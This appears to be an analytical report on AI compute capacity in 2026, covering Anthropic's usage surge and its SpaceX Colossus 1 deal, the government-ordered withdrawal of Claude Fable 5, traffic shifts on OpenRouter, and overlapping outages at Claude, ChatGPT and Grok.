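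The API also had a poor record. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 98.95% uptime over the 90 days to 8 April. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% uptime usual among established cloud companies. Uptime figures don't reflect rationing, because a service that refuses a customer under a rate limit still counts as up.

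But the users who left ChatGPT can't account for most of those 23 hours. More than half of the 90 days came before 28 February, and the Journal says the run of outages began in mid-February. Most of the newcomers were also using the app. Meanwhile, some business customers left Anthropic. The founder of Retool, a software platform, said he preferred Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

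### New users and coding agents

Anthropic's chips had to serve more Claude users just as existing customers were using Claude far more, largely through coding agents. Anthropic cited both increases in April, and blamed consumer growth "in particular" for the poor reliability of its free, Pro, Max and Team plans. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) instead attributed the tight rate caps to demand from developers.

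Anthropic has not published a breakdown of its load, but indirect evidence suggests that heavier use, mostly by developers and businesses, took up much more of its hardware than the new chat users did.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it lost customers in the boycott. Traffic through its API still rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October to 15 billion by the end of March, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI decided to close its video app, Sora, partly to free computation for coding and business products. GitHub and Windsurf, which sell coding tools, also introduced new limits that spring, and the ChatGPT cancellations caused none of these changes.

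Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Its paying consumers grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that most of the new subscribers chose the $20 plan. These new subscriptions alone could not have tripled the company's revenue.

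DeepSeek's 2025 figures work out to about 9,400 users per GPU. At that ratio, the 6.3 million people who joined Claude's daily users would have needed only about 670 GPUs. Claude's models probably need much more computation, and daily users make more requests than occasional ones. But even if each new user needed thirty times as much computation, the total would be about 20,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of what Anthropic rented in May.

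Use per person in the app was also rising. The heaviest users spent 139 minutes a day in it by early April, up from 98 in February, according to Apptopia figures in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT loses ground as rivals gain share in U.S. chatbot market* (2026).

AllMind AI's *Anthropic Chief Admits Explosive Q1 Growth Nearly Broke Computing Capacity* reports that Anthropic had planned for usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. Over a single quarter, this means that usage tripled when the company had expected it to grow about 1.8 times. By the end of March, Anthropic was carrying around two-thirds more load than it had planned for.

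### The Colossus 1 contract

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now part of SpaceX's business. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic promised more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". The same day it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits on paid plans, stopped lowering those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised API limits for its Opus models.

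The announcement came nine and a half weeks after the surge began on 28 February. Techopedia quotes Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, as writing that Claude would start running on Colossus "in the next few days". The first chips were therefore usable about ten weeks into the surge, and on the announced schedule the last would have arrived by week 14. Customers benefited slightly sooner, because Anthropic raised the limits before it could have had most of the hardware.

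Ten weeks is quick for a purchase on this scale, and it was possible because the building, power supply and chips already existed. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus II, according to its securities filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's other contracts were slower. An April agreement with Amazon was to provide "meaningful compute" within three months and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year, and capacity from Google and Broadcom was to start arriving in 2027.

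Only a combined price for capacity at both sites is known. Under the agreements in the filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. Before the filing appeared, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the Colossus 1 deal might bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that the second site's newer chips were to come into use through June.

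Anthropic now depends partly on a competitor for its chips, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Faults at the Memphis site can also affect Anthropic. An outage there on 3 September affected both SpaceX's chatbot and its computing customers, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

### A small share of a large service

On the figures above, ChatGPT had about 50 times as many daily mobile users as Claude in early February, so 1% of ChatGPT's users equalled half of Claude's daily audience. The example service earlier had spare capacity equal to an eighth of its load. It would fill up if a rival 50 times its size lost 0.25% of its users to it, provided each new user brought as much work as an existing one. Claude's new users brought much less, since most of them came to chat, which is probably why logins failed before the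 accelerators did.

ChatGPT could easily have absorbed a move in the other direction. If all 11.3 million of Claude's daily app users had switched, they would have added less than 5% to ChatGPT's mobile audience.

Among businesses, however, Anthropic is larger than OpenAI. According to Alberto, Anthropic receives 40% of what companies spend on language models and OpenAI receives 27%. Spending is only a rough guide to computation, but if a quarter of Anthropic's business customers moved to OpenAI and spent as much there, OpenAI's business sales would rise by 37%. OpenAI would also take on those customers' use of coding agents.

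## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a US government order cut off everyone who used Anthropic's newest model in a single evening, and access did not return for almost three weeks. Unlike the people who left ChatGPT in March, these users could not go back whenever they liked. This is the closest real case to the withdrawal of a leading model, but it caused little visible disruption, largely because the model had been on sale for only three days.

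### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the most capable model the company had offered to the general public and cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Mythos 5, released the same day, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Only a small group of organisations that defend software against attack could use it.

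On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

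The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a model, and later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The scope of the order matters more for capacity than this dispute does, because the order restricted who could use two models but left Anthropic free to run its other models on the same chips.

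According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned to Anthropic's apps and API on 1 July. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* (2026) confirmed that afternoon that users worldwide could reach it. The withdrawal therefore lasted a little under 19 days. Other published accounts differ on when it ended. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 API Is Back* dates the API's return to 19 June, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives 3 July, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the gap down to two weeks.

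Some customers waited less time than that, and others waited longer. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still had no access on 1 July, and Anthropic promised them only that it would restore it "as quickly as possible".

### How customers lost access

The models kept running for more than four hours after the order arrived. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Willison's script received its last answer from Fable just before 9:58 p.m. and an error about a minute later. GitHub (2026) removed Fable from Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day.

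Each request a program sends to the API includes the name of a model. After the cut-off, the API answered requests for Fable with status code 404, "not found", and a message telling the customer to use Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model in Anthropic's range. A 404 has one advantage over the overload codes described earlier, which is that well-written software does not keep retrying the request. But the program stayed broken until someone changed the model's name in its settings.

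People using Claude's own apps had less to do. New sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for Claude users. Sessions already open on Fable presumably returned the same error at the next request. Some companies that build on Claude also switched models for their customers. Cosmic, a content-management company, automatically moved every agent and workflow from Fable to Opus 4.8 (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, 2026).

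The easiest switch was to another Anthropic model. The API's error message recommended Opus 4.8, and Amazon and GitHub both notified customers that it still worked. Customers who wanted to leave Anthropic needed an account with another provider and perhaps had to rewrite their prompts. This steered the displaced demand towards Anthropic, the only operator whose chips the order had just freed.

### Where the traffic went

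The routing service OpenRouter provides the best public data on what users did next. After its launch, Fable 5 handled roughly 205 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, about 5% of the service's traffic. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each developer's share of weekly tokens and concluded that Anthropic had lost business mainly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenRouter was growing quickly at the time, so a developer could lose share while its traffic rose. The table converts the article's shares into tokens.

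| Trillions of prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Xiaomi | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Tencent | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| All traffic | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

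Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% at the end of June. Fable had helped raise the share to that launch-week peak from 19.1% a week earlier. Despite the fall in share, Anthropic handled over a fifth more tokens at the end of June than before Fable's launch. Fable handled about 0.7 trillion tokens in the roughly three and a half days it was available during its launch week, so Anthropic's other models must have handled about 5.2 trillion that week. Two weeks later, they handled 5.6 trillion. That rise is consistent with many of Fable's users returning to Opus, but ordinary growth could also have produced it.

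Daily traffic on OpenRouter suggests that displaced users did not go straight to GLM. Before the order, GLM handled about 63 billion tokens a day there. It handled 42 billion on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday, a working day when nobody had Fable. Traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday 16 June, when Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it published the model's weights. It later settled at around 330 billion. The release came four days after the ban, although *Quantitative Analysis* puts the gap at one day.

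GLM's eventual gain of about 270 billion tokens a day was also larger than all of Fable's earlier traffic on OpenRouter. Some of Fable's users must have tried GLM-5.2. It cost about a tenth as much, and *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranks it second only to Opus 4.8 on three benchmarks of long programming tasks. But a cheap model that good would have attracted plenty of traffic in an ordinary week too. (A few of Fable's users may have reached it earlier without appearing in these figures, because Zhipu first opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its own coding plan, as BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Banned While GLM‑5.2 Opens to All Users* reports.)

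OpenAI's much smaller gain may be better evidence of displaced demand. Its traffic on OpenRouter was flat in the first two weeks of June and then rose by about 70%, even though OpenAI did not launch its next model, GPT-5.6, until July. The increase was some 86 billion tokens a day, about two-fifths of what Fable had handled. GPT-5.5 also uses fewer tokens than its rivals. *Quantitative Analysis* puts a typical task at about 16,000 tokens on GPT-5.5, 41,000 on Opus 4.8 and 42,000 on GLM-5.2. A customer who moved from Claude to OpenAI would therefore have added less to the token count than one who took the same work to GLM.

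MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, is another candidate. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, by the coding-tool maker Kilo, reports that M3 was the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the shutdown. But MiniMax's traffic across all of OpenRouter fell by a fifth over the same two weeks. Kilo's users may have behaved differently from everyone else, or M3 may already have been popular with them.

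These figures are too imprecise to support a claim about one or two percentage points. In the first two weeks, the eight developers' shares add up to almost 100%, which leaves almost no room for the many others on OpenRouter. The article also puts GLM at zero in those weeks, although its own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 with nearly 2% of the traffic.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. In December 2025 it processed about 1 trillion tokens a day, compared with 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's API alone, according to Aubakirova and Midha (2025). By late June it had reached 4.6 trillion a day, about a fifth of what OpenAI's API had handled in March. Chinese open-weight models make up more than half of its usage, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, whereas American companies spend most of their AI budgets on Anthropic and OpenAI. People use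 OpenRouter largely because it makes changing models easy. If even these customers mostly stayed with Claude, customers with direct contracts probably stayed at a higher rate.

### Errors on Opus 4.8

Most of the displaced demand seems to have stayed with Anthropic, so any shortage should have appeared first on Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a minor incident from 02:03 to 02:11 UTC on 13 June, starting four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable. Anthropic gave no cause, but the timing suggests a burst of traffic from Fable or a mistake by engineers reconfiguring the service. The incident lasted eight minutes, on a Friday evening in America when load was probably low.

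The weekend and most of Monday were quiet, with one incident beginning at 06:20 UTC on Monday. On Tuesday 16 June, Opus 4.8 started failing repeatedly. The table combines the list in IsDown (2026) with Pulsetic's *Incident #4692*, Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8* (2026) and three notices from Anthropic, each titled *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026).

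| Start (UTC) | Length | Models affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June, 17:23 | 1 h 57 min | All Sonnet and Opus models, later only Opus 4.8 | Pulsetic |
| 16 June, 19:59 | Unknown | Opus 4.8 | IsDown |
| 16 June, 20:50 | 1 h 12 min | Opus 4.8 | Pingoru |
| 17 June, 00:47 | 2 h 3 min | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Pingoru |
| 17 June, 04:59 | 42 min | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
| 17 June, 08:24 | 1 h 39 min | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
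| 17 June, 15:34 | 54 min | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |

Opus 4.8 had problems for about eight and a half of those 23 hours. In the first incident, about one request in ten failed. A person chatting would hardly notice, but a coding agent that makes 20 requests in a row would have an 88% chance of hitting at least one error and having to retry.

The seven incidents that day were unusual even for Anthropic and call for an explanation. IsDown lists 38 incidents in the 22 days before Fable's release, an average of 1.7 a day, including five on 8 June. Errors on 5 June affected several models for more than three hours, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*. Short failures were so routine that one or two more after 12 June would prove nothing.

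Displaced demand is an obvious possible cause. During the incident that began at 08:24 on 17 June, paying customers received Anthropic's overload code, 529, according to an automated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). However, Opus had no listed incident during the American working day on Monday, when Fable's users were all back at work. Five of the seven incidents also began outside the hours that Anthropic had treated as its weekday peak in March, from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, including one that began at 1 a.m. in New York. A service can return overload codes at quiet times if a fault has taken some of its machines offline, so the codes alone do not show that there were too many users.

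Anthropic had also retired two older models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on 15 June, according to Claude Marketplaces. Their remaining users had to move to newer models just before the trouble started. The timing fits that retirement, a software fault, or both better than it fits the loss of Fable. The withdrawal may still have contributed indirectly, since moving chips from one model to another can cause failures.

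The errors became less frequent after 17 June but did not stop. Opus 4.8 failed for 70 minutes on 19 June, according to another notice from Anthropic, and for 55 minutes on 20 June, according to Pingoru's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026). Several models had errors on 23 June. Anthropic identified the problem within six minutes but did not publish its cause, as The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) points out.

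These records cover only Anthropic, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Google's models slowed down. The OpenRouter traffic gives little reason to think they did. If all of Fable's 205 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter had moved to OpenAI, they would have added less than 1% to the traffic OpenAI's API was already handling in March. Fable's use through Anthropic's own apps and API must have been much larger, but nothing in the public data suggests that much of it moved to OpenAI.

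### Why there was so little disruption

Few customers had come to depend on Fable in three days. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the research firm Forrester argued at the time that companies had not yet built the model deeply into their systems. GitHub's release note shows that this would have been slow, because Copilot introduced Fable gradually and left it off for business customers until an administrator switched it on. Those customers also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, which other Claude models in Copilot did not require. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that can only be the number of people it might have reached, since the free plan did not include it.

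Everyone who lost access to Fable on Friday had been using an older model on Monday, and in most cases that model was still running. Anthropic had also built Opus 4.8 into Fable as a backup to answer requests that Fable's safety filters flagged, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The software for passing work from one model to the other was therefore already in use. A withdrawal a year or two after a model's release would be harder to absorb, because the operator might have retired the older versions by then, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that week.

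Anthropic also kept the chips that had been serving Fable. It has not published how many there were or what it did with them, so their contribution has to be estimated from the difference in computation between Fable and Opus 4.8, for which prices are a rough guide. Kilo puts MiniMax M3's input price of $0.30 per million tokens at a sixteenth of Opus 4.8's, which makes Opus about $5, half the price of Fable. If price were exactly proportional to computation, the freed chips could have served twice as many tokens on Opus as they had on Fable.

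The real margin was probably smaller. New flagship models tend to carry higher profits, so Fable may have needed less than twice as much computation per token as Opus. It also needed fewer tokens for the same work in GitHub's tests. If Opus used 1.5 times as many tokens per task and each token needed 60% as much computation, the load would be 0.9 times the load on Fable. The freed chips could carry that, but with little to spare. Conversations in progress also had to start again without a cache.

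The timing also helped. The cut-off came at about 7 p.m. on a Friday in California, almost two days before offices opened in Asia on Monday. The machines in the Meta engineers' tests took between 11 and 18 minutes to start serving a new model, so even a cautious operator could have reloaded a large fleet over the weekend. If the cut-off had come at noon on a Tuesday, customers would have needed those machines immediately. Anthropic was also bringing new hardware into use. On the schedule it announced in May, the last of the Colossus 1 GPUs should have arrived by early June.

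Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mainly because of the order, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August press report. This could have happened without customers leaving, because someone who moved the same number of tokens from Fable to Opus would have paid Anthropic about half as much. If the order had shut down Anthropic entirely, its customers could not have gone back to Opus or benefited from its chips.

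### The rationed return

Before the government intervened, Anthropic had planned to ration Fable. It wrote in its launch announcement that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers on flat-rate plans would have it at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy usage credits. Anthropic would extend this period if it had the capacity, and hoped eventually to make Fable a standard part of the plans.

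The order therefore deprived subscribers of ten days of included use, from 13 to 22 June. For the remaining eight days of the withdrawal, most of them would have had to pay extra anyway.

When Fable came back on 1 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it until 7 July. Anthropic planned to charge credits for it after that. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the date to 12 July after complaints online. Anthropic later moved the date again, to 19 July. The second extension also kept weekly limits in Claude Code 50% higher than normal, according to Willison (2026). From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable permanently in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, at half of the usage limits. Pro and standard Team subscribers had to buy credits, though they received $100 worth to start with.

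A shortage of chips does not fully explain these decisions. If Anthropic had simply lacked the hardware, complaints and competition could not have produced two extensions and a permanent place in the more expensive plans within three weeks. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change largely to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of similar ability. OpenAI was confident enough in its capacity to suspend the five-hour usage limits on its paid plans that month. Willison accepts that Anthropic's original concern was computing capacity, and wonders whether the company would have to cut back on training to free capacity for users.

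If Anthropic did take chips from training, it had more serving capacity in reserve than its limits on Fable implied. DeepSeek had no such reserve during the day in early 2025. A company in Anthropic's position can choose how much capacity to hold back for research, and in July Anthropic had a commercial reason to hold back less. It might not have the same reason in an emergency elsewhere, particularly if the extra users wanted cheap or free service.

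On 21 July, the day after Fable joined the Max plans, the model had errors for 48 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave no cause. The errors began at 4:19 a.m. in California, when demand there would have been low, so they may have had nothing to do with the new subscribers.

Some of the work that had moved to Opus in June stayed there. Cosmic left its customers' agents on Opus 4.8 unless the customers switched them back. Anthropic's new safety filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one, and Opus answered those. Claude Marketplaces reports that Anthropic had also released a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June and made it the default in Claude Code. In July, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of what companies spent on Anthropic's models, according to figures from the payment-card company Ramp that Willison quotes. Fable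 came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3%. On those figures, a second withdrawal of Fable in July would have displaced less than a tenth of these companies' spending with Anthropic, and less than a third as much as a withdrawal of Opus 4.8.

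## The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 and earlier ones

An outage of a whole chat service is a better test of whether displaced demand can overload a rival than Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable was. Fable's users could stay with Anthropic and use Opus, but users of a service that is down have to wait or go to a competitor. Several AI services failed at the same time in June 2024 and again in September 2026, and both times people suspected that one failure had caused the others. No public evidence confirms this in either case, and ChatGPT's failure in September 2026 probably had another cause.

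### 4 June 2024

ChatGPT went down twice, from 11:49 p.m. Pacific time on 3 June to 4:10 a.m. the next morning and again from 7:14 to 10:07 a.m., for a total of 7 hours 14 minutes (OpenAI, 2024). The software that manages connections to one of ChatGPT's databases had sent the database surges of traffic until it stopped responding. Engineers eventually blocked all traffic to ChatGPT to switch to a backup database. The second outage did not affect OpenAI's API, according to a company statement that PYMNTS quotes, so the accelerators were evidently still working.

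Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed during the second outage, for about an hour according to Israel Hayom (2024). DailyAI (2024) reported a 60% jump in searches for alternatives to ChatGPT and suggested that the people searching had unexpectedly strained the other services. Perplexity is the most likely to have failed for this reason, since Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes its site as over capacity because of a surge in requests. Claude's site showed an error rendering part of the page, which could have come from overloaded web servers or a bug. Google's Gemini mostly kept working.

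But Claude was back by 9:10 a.m. Pacific time, and Perplexity was back at about the same time, though it still failed now and then. ChatGPT was down for almost another hour. If ChatGPT's users had overloaded Claude, they should still have been overloading it at 9:10, unless Anthropic had added servers or was turning people away. Tech Newsday also mentions no trouble at rivals during the first outage, which was longer and covered most of the working morning in Europe.

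Perplexity's message is weaker evidence than it looks, because web companies often show a capacity message whatever has broken. ChatGPT's home page showed one that morning, although the real problem was a database.

### 10 June 2025

The ChatGPT outage a year later is more relevant to spare capacity because the service lost accelerators. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June, a routine update restarted the network software on OpenAI's GPU servers, and many of them lost their connections. At 1:45 the next morning, only about 5% of requests were failing, as engineers shifted work to the remaining machines. Between 2 and 8 a.m., the error rate reached about 35% on ChatGPT and 25% on the API.

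Those six hours run from mid-morning to late afternoon in London and include the start of the working day in New York. The remaining servers could apparently carry the load at night but not during the day, which is consistent with the headroom formula. Engineers were reinstalling the affected servers from 2 a.m., which may have temporarily worsened the shortage. They had no tool for restoring the network connections quickly, and full recovery took until 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the update.

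IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports that the outage lasted over ten hours, searches for Claude nearly doubled, searches for Gemini rose sharply and DeepSeek's traffic increased by 109%. It cites "market intelligence" without saying who measured these changes or over what period. It mentions no failure at any of the three services.

Most people probably waited or tried again. About two in three requests were still succeeding at the worst point, so retrying was easier than opening an account elsewhere. If ChatGPT had about 50 times as many users as Claude, as it did on phones in early 2026, the 35% of ChatGPT's requests that failed were equal to more than 17 times the entire load of Claude's app. If one in twenty of those failed requests had moved to Claude, its load would have nearly doubled. Either fewer than that moved, or Claude had considerable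 spare capacity for short conversations.

### The morning of 3 September 2026

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok all failed within an hour and a half. SpaceX owns xAI. The table combines times from WIRED with Anthropic's and OpenAI's notices, as copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

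| Pacific time | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:23 | Claude | Errors begin on several models |
| 6:26 | Claude | Anthropic's first notice |
| 6:30 | Grok | xAI reports an outage on all platforms |
| 6:41 | Claude | Anthropic has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT, Codex | Routing error begins |
| 7:58 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI's first notice |
| 8:17 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI has a fix in place |
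| 8:25 | Claude | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still affected |
| 8:50 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI's status page reports the fix |
| 9:06 | Claude | Anthropic deploys a fix |
| 9:16 | Claude | Errors end |
| 9:55 | ChatGPT, Codex | OpenAI closes the incident |
| 10:05 | Grok | xAI reports that traffic is healthy again |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. But OpenAI told WIRED that it had a solution in place at 8:17, and its incident stayed open afterwards while engineers watched the recovery. By that account, the three outages overlapped for only about 34 minutes.

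Some users also complained about Gemini. Google did not confirm a problem, and its cloud service's incident history lists none for Gemini that day, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

The three companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed "a routing error" that made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. An Anthropic spokesperson called Claude's failure an "infrastructure issue" but did not name a supplier. SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

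### Whether Claude's and Grok's users overloaded ChatGPT

ITPro reports a theory circulating on X that Grok and Claude users rushed to ChatGPT when their own services failed, and brought it down too. The timing is consistent with this. When ChatGPT's trouble began, Claude had been failing for 80 minutes and Grok for at least 73, long enough for many people to give up waiting. It was also mid-morning in New York, when demand is high. Codex, the obvious substitute for programmers who use Claude Code, failed as well. Coding agents need far more computation per person than chat does, so ChatGPT's much larger user base is only partial assurance that it could absorb these users.

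ChatGPT's recovery is harder to reconcile with the theory. ChatGPT recovered after OpenAI's fix at 8:17, but some Claude models kept failing for another 59 minutes and Grok for another 108, so displaced users should still have been arriving throughout that time.

The errors also look more like misdirected traffic than overload. According to an automated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), people trying to open ChatGPT got 404 ("not found") errors and could not log in. An overloaded service would normally return 503 or 429. Either problem could explain the failed logins, since Claude's logins also failed in March when new users were arriving.

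OpenAI had admitted to a capacity shortage five weeks earlier. OpenAI (2026) reported that some ChatGPT conversations failed on 30 July, from 6:20 to 7:47 a.m. Pacific time, because it did not have enough capacity for the processing they required. Engineers began adding capacity at 7:26, moved more to the worst-affected area at 7:37, and restored service at 7:47. Having published this, OpenAI had little reason to disguise a shortage as a routing error in September, especially since a surge of customers from two competitors would have been a more flattering explanation.

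Spillover could still have contributed indirectly if engineers made the routing error while rearranging traffic to handle extra load. OpenAI did not mention extra load in its statement to WIRED, but traffic figures for the hour before 7:43 would show whether there was any.

### Overload with capacity to spare

A routing error can overload a service without any new users. On 14 July 2026, some users could not load ChatGPT's website, sign in or start a session from 4:39 to 5:19 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traced the failure to a settings change that sent much more web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. Engineers reversed the change at 5:18, and the service recovered within about a minute. They added no machines, so the service must already have had enough capacity.

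The example service from the start of the report shows how this happens. It has 100 units of capacity, can use 90% of them and carries a load of 80. Suppose a faulty setting sends half of the load to a fifth of the machines. Those machines can serve 18 units and receive 40, so 22 units, more than a quarter of the total load, fail or wait. This happens even though total headroom is still 10, because the other machines can serve 72 and receive only 40, which leaves 32 idle.

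A sudden move of users between providers could cause the same kind of failure, because new traffic does not spread evenly over a fleet. It may all arrive through one region or login system, or be for one model. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the July change from overloading the machines that received the traffic. OpenAI has since promised to limit how much traffic its staff can shift at once, but those limits would not affect a surge of users from other providers.

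### The data centre in Memphis

A shared data centre explains the Claude and Grok outages much better. The two services failed within seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic rents all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Memphis. SpaceX also apologised to its compute partners, which shows that the outage affected customers as well as Grok. Anthropic is the best known of those customers.

Other details are also consistent with the loss of a data centre. An automated summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions code 529, Anthropic's code for overload, which customers would expect to see if part of the fleet went offline at a busy hour. Anthropic identified the cause 15 minutes after its first notice, and the loss of a data centre is not hard to spot. Its list of affected models included versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but no Sonnet model. This would fit if Anthropic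 ran many of its larger models in Memphis and the smaller ones elsewhere, though it has not published where it runs them.

WIRED adds that Sonnet 5 seemed to briefly have similar trouble shortly after 9 a.m. Opus users may have moved to it, or engineers may have taken some of its chips to restore Opus. Either would be a kind of spillover within one company.

Anthropic has not confirmed that the Memphis outage affected Claude, and the recovery times leave some doubt. Claude was working again 49 minutes before xAI declared Grok healthy. If the outage did affect Claude, Anthropic could have recovered sooner by moving its work to chips it rents from other suppliers, or SpaceX could have restored its customers' part of the site first. Anthropic also wrote that it had "deployed" a fix, which is what a company would normally write about a software fault. SpaceX did not say in its statement which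 of its Memphis buildings had failed, what had broken or how many chips were lost.

If the shared Memphis site caused the outages, a customer who kept Grok as a backup for Claude had no backup that morning. The two companies compete for customers and train separate models, so a buyer could mistake them for independent suppliers. It would be the same mistake to add Grok's headroom to Claude's when estimating spare capacity, because one failure can remove both. The shared site would matter less if a government withdrew one Claude model, since the building would keep running.

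There is no sign that OpenAI uses the Memphis site, so this explanation does not extend to ChatGPT.

### A shared network supplier, or coincidence

One of the first explanations people considered was a failure at a network supplier, which could have affected all three companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, told ITPro that its services were operating normally. The 80 minutes between Claude's failure and ChatGPT's also make a shared network fault less likely, because such a fault would usually affect everyone at about the same time.

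They don't rule it out, because a supplier's fault can come in stages. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted traffic into and out of one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. Service first recovered at 11:16, but the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks then caused a second wave of disruption, and full recovery took until 2:26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). A similar sequence could have affected Claude first and ChatGPT later. That would be surprising, though, because a failed data centre already explained Grok's outage and OpenAI had found a routing error.

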